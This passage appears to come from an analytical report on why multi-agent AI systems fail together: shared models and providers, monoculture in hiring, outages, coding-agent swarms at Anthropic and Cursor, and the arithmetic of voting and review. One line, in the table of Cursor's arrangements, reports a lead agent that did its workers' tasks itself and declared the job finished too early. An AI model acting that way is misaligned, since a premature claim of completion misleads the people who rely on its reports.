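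Suppose the worker on battery prices sends its figures to the orchestrator by two routes. This protects the report if one message gets lost, but it doesn't help if the worker took the figures from an outdated price list. A second worker with a different list might reveal the problem, if someone compares the two sets of figures.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that looks up chemical hazards. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the hazard codes from them. The paper points out that replacing the third agent with three models that vote can't correct the result if the first agent has found the wrong page.

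Their test left out that danger because they gave the three models saved copies of the right pages. Even so, the vote did not beat the best model, GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes in 90 runs while the vote made one. The test covered only nine substances, with ten runs each, so it was too small to show whether the vote and GPT-5-mini differ in reliability. The vote did protect against the weakest model, which failed in 30 runs.

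Tunctürk and colleagues also included a beta factor for agents in their calculation, but they assumed a range of values instead of measuring one. They applied it to the strongest model's failure rate, so the calculated rate of shared failures can't exceed that model's own failure rate on the saved pages. A wrong page from the first agent would need a separate term, just as loss of power does at a nuclear plant. The vote-counting step also needs its own term, which they included. If that step failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

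Apart from any protection they give, different sources can make a team more capable. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compared a majority vote with three methods that used the same amount of computation: debate, a shared blackboard, and a coordinator that delegates subtasks. When every agent already had all the evidence, none of the three did better than the vote on any of six benchmarks. In that case, messages mostly repeat what the agents already know. On a task with more documents than any one agent could read, groups that divided the reading did better than the vote.

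But dividing the reading also removes the overlap that would expose an error, so an orchestrator with a fixed budget has to choose between having more sources read once and fewer sources read twice. It could reserve second readings for the sources of facts that several chapters depend on, such as the battery price.

### Small models and short questions

Every agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment ran on an open Qwen model with 9, 14 or 122 billion parameters, and all agents in a team used the same model. The strongest models of late 2026 might detect more of the altered facts, especially those about well-known subjects covered in their training data. Training data would help less with a new price or an unpublished company figure.

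Nothing in the experiment suggests that model size alone solves the problem. The 122-billion-parameter model was the most accurate without false inputs, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points under common exposure. Comparing points lost makes the largest model look somewhat worse than it is, because a team that starts at 34% can't lose more than 34 points. The 14-billion-parameter model's mesh lost 30 points, almost four fifths of its right answers.

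The choice of task may matter more than the choice of model. The agents in the experiment answered questions from the text they received and didn't use tools. An agent with web search could open another source and find the contradiction, much as Zhou and colleagues' workers recovered by obtaining the data again. It could also take ten more steps that rely on the false fact before anyone checks it. A company therefore can't use the loss of 16 to 27 points on short questions to estimate how much a shared false input would damage a long job.

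Becker and colleagues' results make it less likely that the effect is specific to Qwen, since their three models come from other developers. But they too used short questions and agents without search. For the debates, they also selected passages that two of these models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, had classified as supporting the wrong answer. On the moral and commonsense questions, the selected passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the excluded passages.

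## Many deployments that depend on one model or provider

A fault in a popular model, or in its provider's software, can affect thousands of otherwise unrelated companies. This dependence is called *monoculture*, after the farming practice in which one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong.

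### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. A firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluators or with a vendor's algorithm, which gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. The algorithm is more accurate than the human evaluators, but the two firms' evaluators make their mistakes independently.

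Suppose there are three applicants, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. The human evaluators rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. (These figures come from the Mallows model of ranking errors, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the humans and 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

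| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 each would get if neither did.

When two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks the best applicant last, neither firm hires that person, which happens 12.7% of the time. The rate falls to 11.6% when the firms use separate evaluators, because the second firm's evaluators may recognise someone the first firm's overlooked.

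Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

1. If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is worth more on average than the second choice on the same list. It follows that the firm hiring second prefers a separate ranking to a copy of its rival's. In the example, if the algorithm were only as accurate as the humans, the second firm would get 105.4 with its own evaluators and 100 with the shared ranking.
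2. The firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better people behind. In the example, a firm using its own evaluators gets 105.4 after a rival that did the same, and 102.9 after a rival that used the algorithm.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluators. A perfect algorithm would be worth using, so as the algorithm gradually improves, the firm must at some point be indifferent between the two. At that point, the firm does as well sharing the algorithm as it does using its own evaluators against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, it does worse in either case than if both firms used their own evaluators. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but both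 are still worse off than if neither used it.

The range of accuracy in which sharing an algorithm does harm can be narrow. In the example, both firms adopt the algorithm and lose by it only if it ranks the best applicant first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would keep its own evaluators, and above it, both firms gain from sharing. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that losses can be much larger when some applicants would cost a firm more than they produce.

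The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of ranking errors. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard alternative, sharing a ranking has no effect beyond that of the ranking's accuracy. In a simulation with 15 applicants and another kind of error, the second firm did better with the shared ranking.

Later papers suggest that the total loss may be smaller. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they account for their rivals' behaviour instead of simply following the algorithm's recommendation. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models.

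All of these losses depend on competition for the same people. The argument doesn't apply to two companies whose agents write separate battery reports, because those agents don't compete with each other. It might apply if the companies' purchasing agents ran on one model and all tried to order from the same small supplier.

### People whom every system rejects

A small loss in the average can hide a large loss for one applicant, who may get no interview anywhere if every firm uses the same software. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a *systemic failure* when every system fails the same person. They measure it with the ratio

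$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom all systems fail}}{\text{product of the systems' separate failure rates}}.$$

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, we would expect 1% of applicants to be wrongly refused by both. If the actual figure is 5%, *H* is 5% / 1% = 5. The numerator is the co-failure rate, measured over people instead of questions.

A high ratio doesn't prove that sharing is the cause, because some people's cases are hard for any system. Bommasani and colleagues therefore varied the amount of sharing. They trained simple models to make two predictions from German credit records and three from US census data, such as whether a person has health insurance. The models for the different predictions learned either from the same people's records or from different people's. They generally failed the same individuals more often when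 they had learned from the same records, although error rates were almost identical in the two settings.

The models showed little sign of failing the same racial groups in the census data. The repeated failures fell on particular individuals, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss them.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers for photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and some by adapting an existing image model called CLIP. Contrary to their expectations, the classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those built on CLIP, possibly because they had seen only the celebrity photographs and picked up the same quirks from them. With text, the classifiers that kept the shared language model unchanged had the most failures in common, as expected. But adjusting 0.08% of the model's parameters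 reduced shared failures about as much as adjusting all of them. The number of parameters two systems share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

### Errors across hundreds of models

Those experiments used small models from 2022 or earlier. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

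| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well each of 60 resumes fitted each of 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs. People had rated 450 of the pairs, and the models tended to deviate from those ratings in the same direction.

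Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted figure is 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added five points, a common developer added seven, and a common base architecture added eight. For the resumes, the effect of a common developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

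A buyer can't always tell which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A company that used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against the errors they shared.

All of these models are now out of date. The 2026 panels of judges suggest the pattern has persisted, since GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together provided only 1.4 effective votes. But those panels were small, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with hundreds of current models.

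### The same models in a job market

Kim, Garg and colleagues used the resume ratings to simulate hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% received none. If all the firms use one model, they interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% receive none.

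Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. The simulation also let one person collect 20 interviews, although nobody can take 20 jobs. Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job to fill. The number of jobs was fixed, so sharing a model mainly changed who got them. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply to every firm. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

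The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, which missed more of the applicants whom people had rated highest. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models shared more errors than a random selection of models did, but their accuracy mattered more than the lost diversity, as it did with voting panels.

### Two slow faults at Anthropic

The shared errors described so far are built into the models, but a provider can also introduce a fault while running a good model. In August and September 2025, bugs at Anthropic lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more severe on 29 August. A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and engineers later found that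 it had also affected Opus 3.

The first bug sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request affected. The shares were far lower for customers using the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Anthropic didn't open an incident until early September, about a month after the bug began. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic's evaluations weren't sensitive enough to detect the problem, and the complaints didn't point to a single cause because there were three bugs.

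A similar problem occurred in the spring of 2026, but this time the fault was in the software around the model, which matters more for agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, the toolkit developers use to build their own agents.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but users found the tool less intelligent |
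| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic later called wrong. Most users kept the new default even after the company added notices about it. The second was a programming error that got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments hid it from the engineers. They needed more than a week to find the cause.

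Anthropic does not say what share of traffic these changes affected. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline that was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in complaints. Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

Customers have trouble seeing such a fault because daily failure counts vary by chance. Suppose the fault raises the share of failed jobs from 5% to 8%. A company with 100 jobs a day then averages eight failures a day instead of five, but even without the fault, one day in eight has at least eight failures. Over a week, expected failures rise from 35 to 56, an increase of about 3.6 standard deviations, so a company that grades every job would probably notice. A provider with a million jobs a day could see the change almost at once if it knew which jobs had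 failed, but it usually doesn't and has to rely on complaints and its own tests.

### Outages

Outages are easier to notice, and they show how much one provider's products and models have in common. On 4 March 2026, a scheduling system at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued tasks at once, which reduced the capacity available to several models for about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's incident report for that day. Giving each worker a different OpenAI model might not have kept a team running. On 25 July, a faulty configuration update disrupted the login service, and with it ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's report on that incident.

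A provider's own supplier can also cause an outage. On 23 July, failed network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers cut traffic to and from one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against attacks then caused a second disruption. The whole incident lasted nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI's report on it.

A backup provider might not have helped on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" who were also affected, but nobody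 has confirmed a common cause.

Whether chance could plausibly explain three providers being down at once depends on what counts as an outage. If each provider has one independent two-hour outage a month, all three will be down at the same moment about once in 3,600 years. If each has one every other day, this will happen about once a year. Small disruptions are common, so the coincidence on its own is weak evidence of a shared cause.

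### Agreement that looks like confirmation

A shared error can be harder to notice than an outage. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how agents built on one model can all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, which it calls *monoculture collapse*. A supervisor who sees five agents agree will probably take it as confirmation, and monitoring software may do the same. The institute recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign when a question is ambiguous or new, and adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules.

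In the report behind that article, Reid and colleagues distinguish monoculture collapse from *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce one another's errors. The two look the same to a supervisor, but only conformity bias requires the agents to exchange messages.

Even unanimous judges can be wrong, but disagreements are still the better place to start for someone with time to check only a few answers. In Kohli's test of nine judges, the majority's answer was wrong about 37% of the time when the judges disagreed, compared with 9% when they were unanimous.

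### One fault and one repair

People usually answer worries about monoculture by saying that a shared system is easier to repair. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that improving a widely used model or dataset benefits everyone who builds on it. Anthropic's faults in 2026 support this. By 20 April, the company had undone all three changes for every user, none of whom had to find the bug themselves. Users also helped find the problems by sending in specific examples, and a thousand people using one product can produce more evidence about a rare bug than the users of a thousand different products.

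However, the same update mechanism had delivered the faults, and five weeks passed between the first change and its reversal. Whether sharing software is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly faults are found. If 100 companies run separate software, and each has one fault a year that takes a month to find, about eight companies have a fault at any time. If they share software that has one fault a year, and together they find it in two weeks, the average company loses half as much time, but all 100 lose the same two weeks. That may be acceptable to a company that can wait for its battery report, but not to customers who rely on one another as backups.

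Errors in the model itself are also harder to fix. A provider can withdraw a bad instruction within days, but if a model misreads a certain kind of chart, customers may have to wait for a new model. The new model may make the same mistake, since more accurate models tend to have more errors in common.

### Faults that another topology would not remove

A company that ran its battery report on Claude Code in early April 2026 could have used an orchestrator with workers, a team of peers or five separate voters. With any of these arrangements, every agent would have had the same default reasoning effort and the same bug in idle sessions. Changing something the agents shared could have helped in each case.

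| Fault | What the agents shared | What could have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude bugs, August–September 2025 | Anthropic's servers | Another provider, or in most cases the same model through another cloud |
| Claude Code changes, March–April 2026 | The software around the model | The same model called directly through the API |
| OpenAI capacity loss, 4 March 2026 | A scheduling system | Another provider, or trying again after half an hour |
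| OpenAI network failure, 23 July 2026 | A supplier's network | A provider that doesn't depend on that network |
| A misconception common to leading models | Probably similar training | A check against a source, or a person who knows the subject |

Topology matters when a fault affects only some requests. In its worst hour, the 2025 bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If those requests were chosen at random and all gave wrong answers, an orchestrator that planned a job in one request would have had a 16% chance of sending out a bad plan. To corrupt a majority vote among five agents, the bug would have had to affect at least three of them, which has a probability of about 3%. Voting loses this advantage if the provider sends all of one customer's requests to the same faulty server, because the five votes then fail together.

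## Software projects built by many coding agents

In 2026, software companies had dozens or hundreds of agents write a single program over days or weeks. On long jobs, agents change files that other agents are using, which rarely happens in experiments with short tasks. The fullest accounts come from Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Both companies sell the tools they describe, and their large projects had no controls like those in Kim and colleagues' comparison of topologies. The accounts are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

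### Sixteen agents and one kernel

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software, Git, forced the second to pick another. The agents usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

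Running 16 agents in parallel worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 of them no longer helped.

The agents had no orchestrator but still got in each other's way. This happened even though each fix may have been correct, because they were all working on the same program and got stuck on the same bug. The claim files couldn't divide the work among them because there was only one task to claim. An orchestrator might not have done better, since it would have needed to know where the other bugs were to assign them to different agents.

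### An existing compiler as a reference

Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established compiler known to compile the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the cause by recompiling some of those files with GCC.

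Suppose that 20 of the kernel's files each expose a different bug, and each agent tests a random 5% of all the files. An agent then gets one of the 20 on average, and any two agents have only about a 5% chance of having one of them in common. Agents can now fix different bugs at the same time without a coordinator to assign them.

Random selection is much worse at finding faults that involve two files. In the example, an agent has a 0.25% chance of getting both files in a particular pair, and the chance that at least one of the 16 agents gets both is about 4%. Carlini still had to search separately for pairs of files that each worked alone but failed together.

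Changes by different agents can fail when combined even if each works alone. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tested pairs of changes that each passed the tests alone and had no conflicting lines of text. On tasks built around 12 functions from Django, a web framework, the changes interfered with each other 97% of the time. When an agent was given an ideal message describing the other agent's change, the recovery rate was 82%. The tasks were designed to produce this interference, so the 97% is not an estimate of how common it is in ordinary projects.

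An agent can also mislead another without sending a message. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which one agent created a test file, a second agent replaced it with its own, and the first agent carried on with the wrong file. A check on messages between agents would miss this kind of cascade.

Carlini reports that the finished compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build a working Linux kernel, though on one type of processor it still calls GCC for part of the start-up code. Simon Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini doesn't report how many fixes the agents overwrote or how much faster they worked with GCC as a reference, and he didn't run the project with an orchestrator for comparison.

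The project shows that a team of agents can work without an orchestrator, but someone still has to divide the work. Carlini did much of this by designing the tests, which took most of his effort. He also let each agent run its own random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. If all 16 agents use 10% samples, together they cover about 81% of the tests. The GCC method also needs an existing program that does the same job, which a company building something new won't have.

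### Twenty equal agents and one shared file

Cursor also began without a hierarchy of agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes a team of equal agents that used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't take the same task. But agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. *Towards self-driving codebases*, which Lin published a month later, puts the figure at one to three, so it is probably a rough estimate.

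For waiting to cut the output of twenty agents to that of two or three, each agent would have had to hold the lock for a third to a half of the working time each task required. Suppose a task takes an agent an hour, including 20 minutes with the lock. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team can finish at most three tasks an hour, however many agents it has. If each task needs the lock for 30 minutes, the limit is two.

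Cursor's team of agents had no leader, but the file they shared was a single point of failure. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends shared storage as a way to avoid single points of failure, because the other agents can continue if one stops. In Cursor's team, however, agents sometimes failed while holding the lock. The guide also lists locking as a known remedy for duplicate work, and Cursor's experience shows a risk of using it.

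Lin's team then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. Lin inferred from watching the agents that the lack of hierarchy caused this, but he doesn't report how many tasks they avoided.

### Planners and workers

Cursor went through several kinds of hierarchy before it found one that ran reliably.

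| Arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|
| A planner writes a plan, one lead agent assigns the tasks to workers, and a judge decides whether to run another round | Coordination improved, but the slowest worker held up the rest and the plan couldn't adapt |
| One lead agent plans and assigns tasks continuously | The lead agent stopped starting workers, did their work itself and declared the job finished too early |
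| Planners divide the work among subplanners, and workers report to whichever planner requested the task | The system ran for a week without intervention |

The second arrangement failed at the orchestrator. Lin thinks the orchestrator had too many jobs, since it had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code and merge the results. In the final arrangement, planners write no code, and workers communicate only through a report at the end of each task.

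The team also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. A single integrator handling the work of hundreds of agents had become a bottleneck, and Lin judged that the errors it might catch didn't justify the delay.

The system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin mentioned hundreds of agents working at once in his posts, but he told Willison there were about 2,000 at the peak. The system made up to 1,000 commits (recorded changes) an hour. These figures don't measure the quality of the browser, and Lin says the team expected imperfect code.

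When the team required every commit to be free of errors, many agents sometimes tried to fix the same error at once, even with planners in charge. A typo could halt the whole system, and workers abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Much the same happened with the Linux kernel, where one fault also blocked everyone, so the lack of an orchestrator can't be the only cause of this duplicated work. Lin's remedy was to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and have an agent clean up the code before release.

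The hierarchy also did not correct bad instructions from people. Lin blames the original specification for the design of the browser's first version, which could not be extended into a full browser. Agents told to implement web standards spent their time on obscure features.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy, because Cursor also rewrote its prompts as it changed the arrangement. Lin believes prompts matter more than the models or the software that runs them. A fair test would compare the hierarchy with agents of equal rank whose prompts had received as much work.

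### Two versions of Cursor's hierarchy

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published by Cursor in July 2026, offers a better comparison. It gave an old and a new version of the planner-and-worker system the same task, models and time limit, but it didn't compare a hierarchy with a team of peers. The agents had to recreate the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, without its source code or tests. Lin's team graded the results with SQLite's own tests, which the agents didn't know about.

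After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models it used, and the old system passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old system was so disordered that the team paused it before two hours had passed.

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old system, under two hours | New system, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts (changes that clash) | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
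| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system also made commits about 70 times as fast as the new one, which is a reason not to infer much from the browser project's commit count.

Planners caused some of the disorder by unknowingly building the same component in different ways. The old system ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Adding planners had relieved the overloaded lead agent, but the planners now needed coordination. In the new system, planners must make sure no two branches of the hierarchy decide the same question, and they record their decisions in shared documents.

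Cursor also changed how it handles merge conflicts. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July, he had found that they were bad at it and usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. The new system gives each conflict to a neutral agent. Lin had inferred his January conclusion from a project that seemed to be going well, but closer measurement did not support it.

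The new system included many other changes, such as a way to break up oversized files and several reviewers with different information or different models. Lin suspects that the reviewers helped a great deal because their errors were "decorrelated", but he doesn't report how often they missed the same error. He also appears to have run each version only once with each set of models. The difference in conflicts is too large to dismiss as luck, but we can't tell which change produced it.

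The agents in the new system also write a guide to the project. Every agent starts with the guide's index in its context, so the index carries the same risk as any shared instruction file.

### One vague assignment, several identical searches

An orchestrator can cause duplicate work by writing vague assignments. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described an early version of Claude Research in which the lead agent gave workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The workers couldn't notice the overlap because they didn't communicate with each other.

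Duplicate searches waste money, can leave part of the question unanswered and may look like independent confirmation. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each worker a goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Anthropic doesn't report how often workers duplicated searches before or after the change.

On Anthropic's internal test, the system did 90.2% better overall with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 workers than a single Opus 4 agent did. This is weak evidence that the orchestrator itself helped, because Anthropic didn't compare the system with agents that worked as peers or voted, and the system used far more tokens than the single agent. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for single agents. On another test, which involved finding obscure information online,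 token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Coding agents can also avoid duplicate work without a hierarchy. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) built a shared log where agents record the tasks they claim and the changes they make, without a central server. In Sarkar's tests, the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. Each agent has its own copy of the log, and the copies end up identical without losing any entries. This avoids the waiting that severely slowed Cursor's first team, but claiming tasks would not have kept the agents working on the Linux kernel from repeating each other's work, because they all had the same task.

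### Identical agents make identical choices

Agents that run on the same model also tend to choose the same task or method when nobody assigns them one. In one experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In another, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a compiler that can compile itself or a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images). Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

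Such behaviour can overload a shared resource even when no single agent's choice would do much harm. In a third experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a turn up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic also tested whether a leader would help by giving teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some teams received only a general instruction to work together, others had prescribed roles, and others had one agent as chief executive to assign the work. The choice of instructions made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit that appears only when agents are capable of the task. The chief executive's authority also came only from a prompt, whereas Cursor's software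 controlled who could report to whom.

How well the agents combined their work clearly depended on the model. Teams of 80 agents on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but completed few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and merged most of their work. The compiler team had managed with Opus 4.6, perhaps because it had only 16 agents and much better tests.

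## Hierarchy, peer exchange and voting in one worked calculation

The software teams at Cursor and Anthropic differed in prompts, tools and models as well as in who reported to whom. A calculation can keep the agents the same and change only how the team combines their work. The error rates below are invented unless a study is named, so the results show how each arrangement responds to particular faults, not how often a real team will fail.

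### Two reviewers in sequence or in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) makes this kind of comparison for organisations of people who judge projects and sometimes make mistakes. In the paper's *hierarchy*, a lower bureau and then a higher one must approve a project. In its *polyarchy*, either of two firms can take a project on, so one that the first firm rejects gets a second chance at the other.

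If each reviewer approves a project with probability *a*, and the reviewers err independently, the chances of acceptance are

$$\text{hierarchy: } a^2, \qquad \text{polyarchy: } 1-(1-a)^2.$$

Suppose agents review chapters of the battery report, and each approves 80% of good chapters and 30% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good chapters accepted | Bad chapters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
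| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

Requiring both approvals cuts false acceptances from 30% to 9% but raises false rejections from 20% to 36%. Accepting a chapter on either approval raises false acceptances and cuts false rejections.

The two rules for pairs differ only on chapters with mixed reviews, which make up 32% of the good chapters and 42% of the bad ones. If good and bad chapters are equally common, and accepting a bad one does as much harm as rejecting a good one, rejecting the chapters with mixed reviews is better. But if nine chapters in ten are good, most chapters with mixed reviews are good, and rejecting them is better only if accepting a bad chapter does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

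In a 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz also let reviewers adjust their standards. A firm in a polyarchy knows that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it sets a stricter standard than a bureau whose approvals will be rechecked. A polyarchy then no longer necessarily accepts more good projects than a hierarchy.

Their hierarchy is a chain of approvals with no division of work, and their firms don't exchange messages as peers do. The model therefore applies to the step where agents check a result, whatever the team's topology. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends it to committees that accept a project if at least *k* of *n* members approve. Majority rule is best if reviewers are equally likely to make either mistake and a project picked at random is worth nothing on average. Otherwise, a stricter or more lenient rule may be better.

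Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which approved or rejected items such as programs and factual claims. Choosing *k* according to how bad each of the two mistakes is, while treating errors as independent, lowered the average loss by 13% compared with majority rule. Also accounting for correlation increased the reduction to 16%. A company with several reviewing agents should therefore start by deciding which mistake is worse.

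### Five votes on one question

Now let five agents answer the same question, which has two possible answers, and let each be wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if at least three agents are. If each agent errs independently with probability *q*, this happens with probability

$$M(q) = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5.$$

For *q* = 0.1, the result is about 0.9%.

Suppose instead that a fifth of each agent's errors come from a cause that affects all five, which is a beta factor of 0.2. The common cause then makes everyone wrong on 2% of questions, and on the rest each agent errs separately about 8% of the time. The majority is wrong with probability

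$$0.02 + 0.98 \times M(0.08) \approx 0.024.$$

More than four fifths of this 2.4% comes from the common cause. With nine agents the figure is 2.03%, and adding more cannot bring it below 2%. Halving the agents' separate errors would lower the five-agent figure only to 2.1%, while halving the common cause would lower it to 1.4%.

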